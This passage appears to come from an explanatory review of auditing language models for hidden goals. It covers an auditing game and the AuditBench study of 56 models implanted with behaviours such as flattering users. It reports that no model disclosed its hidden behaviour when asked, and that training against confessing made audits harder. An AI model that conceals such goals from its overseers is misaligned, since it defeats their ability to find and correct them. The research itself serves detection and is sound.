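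The three successful teams could inspect the model's activations and training data, while the fourth could only prompt it. Internal access may therefore have helped. But the successful teams also ran behavioural tests and searched the training data, so their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

*AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. None of the models disclosed its hidden behaviour when asked directly. An automated investigator tried to identify each behaviour using different sets of tools. With the most effective tools, other language models wrote varied prompts for the model under investigation, which tests its behaviour from the outside.

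Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models trained on artificial documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and more thorough training against confessing made auditing harder. A tool's success rate on implanted goals is therefore an uncertain guide to how well it would find an unintended goal.
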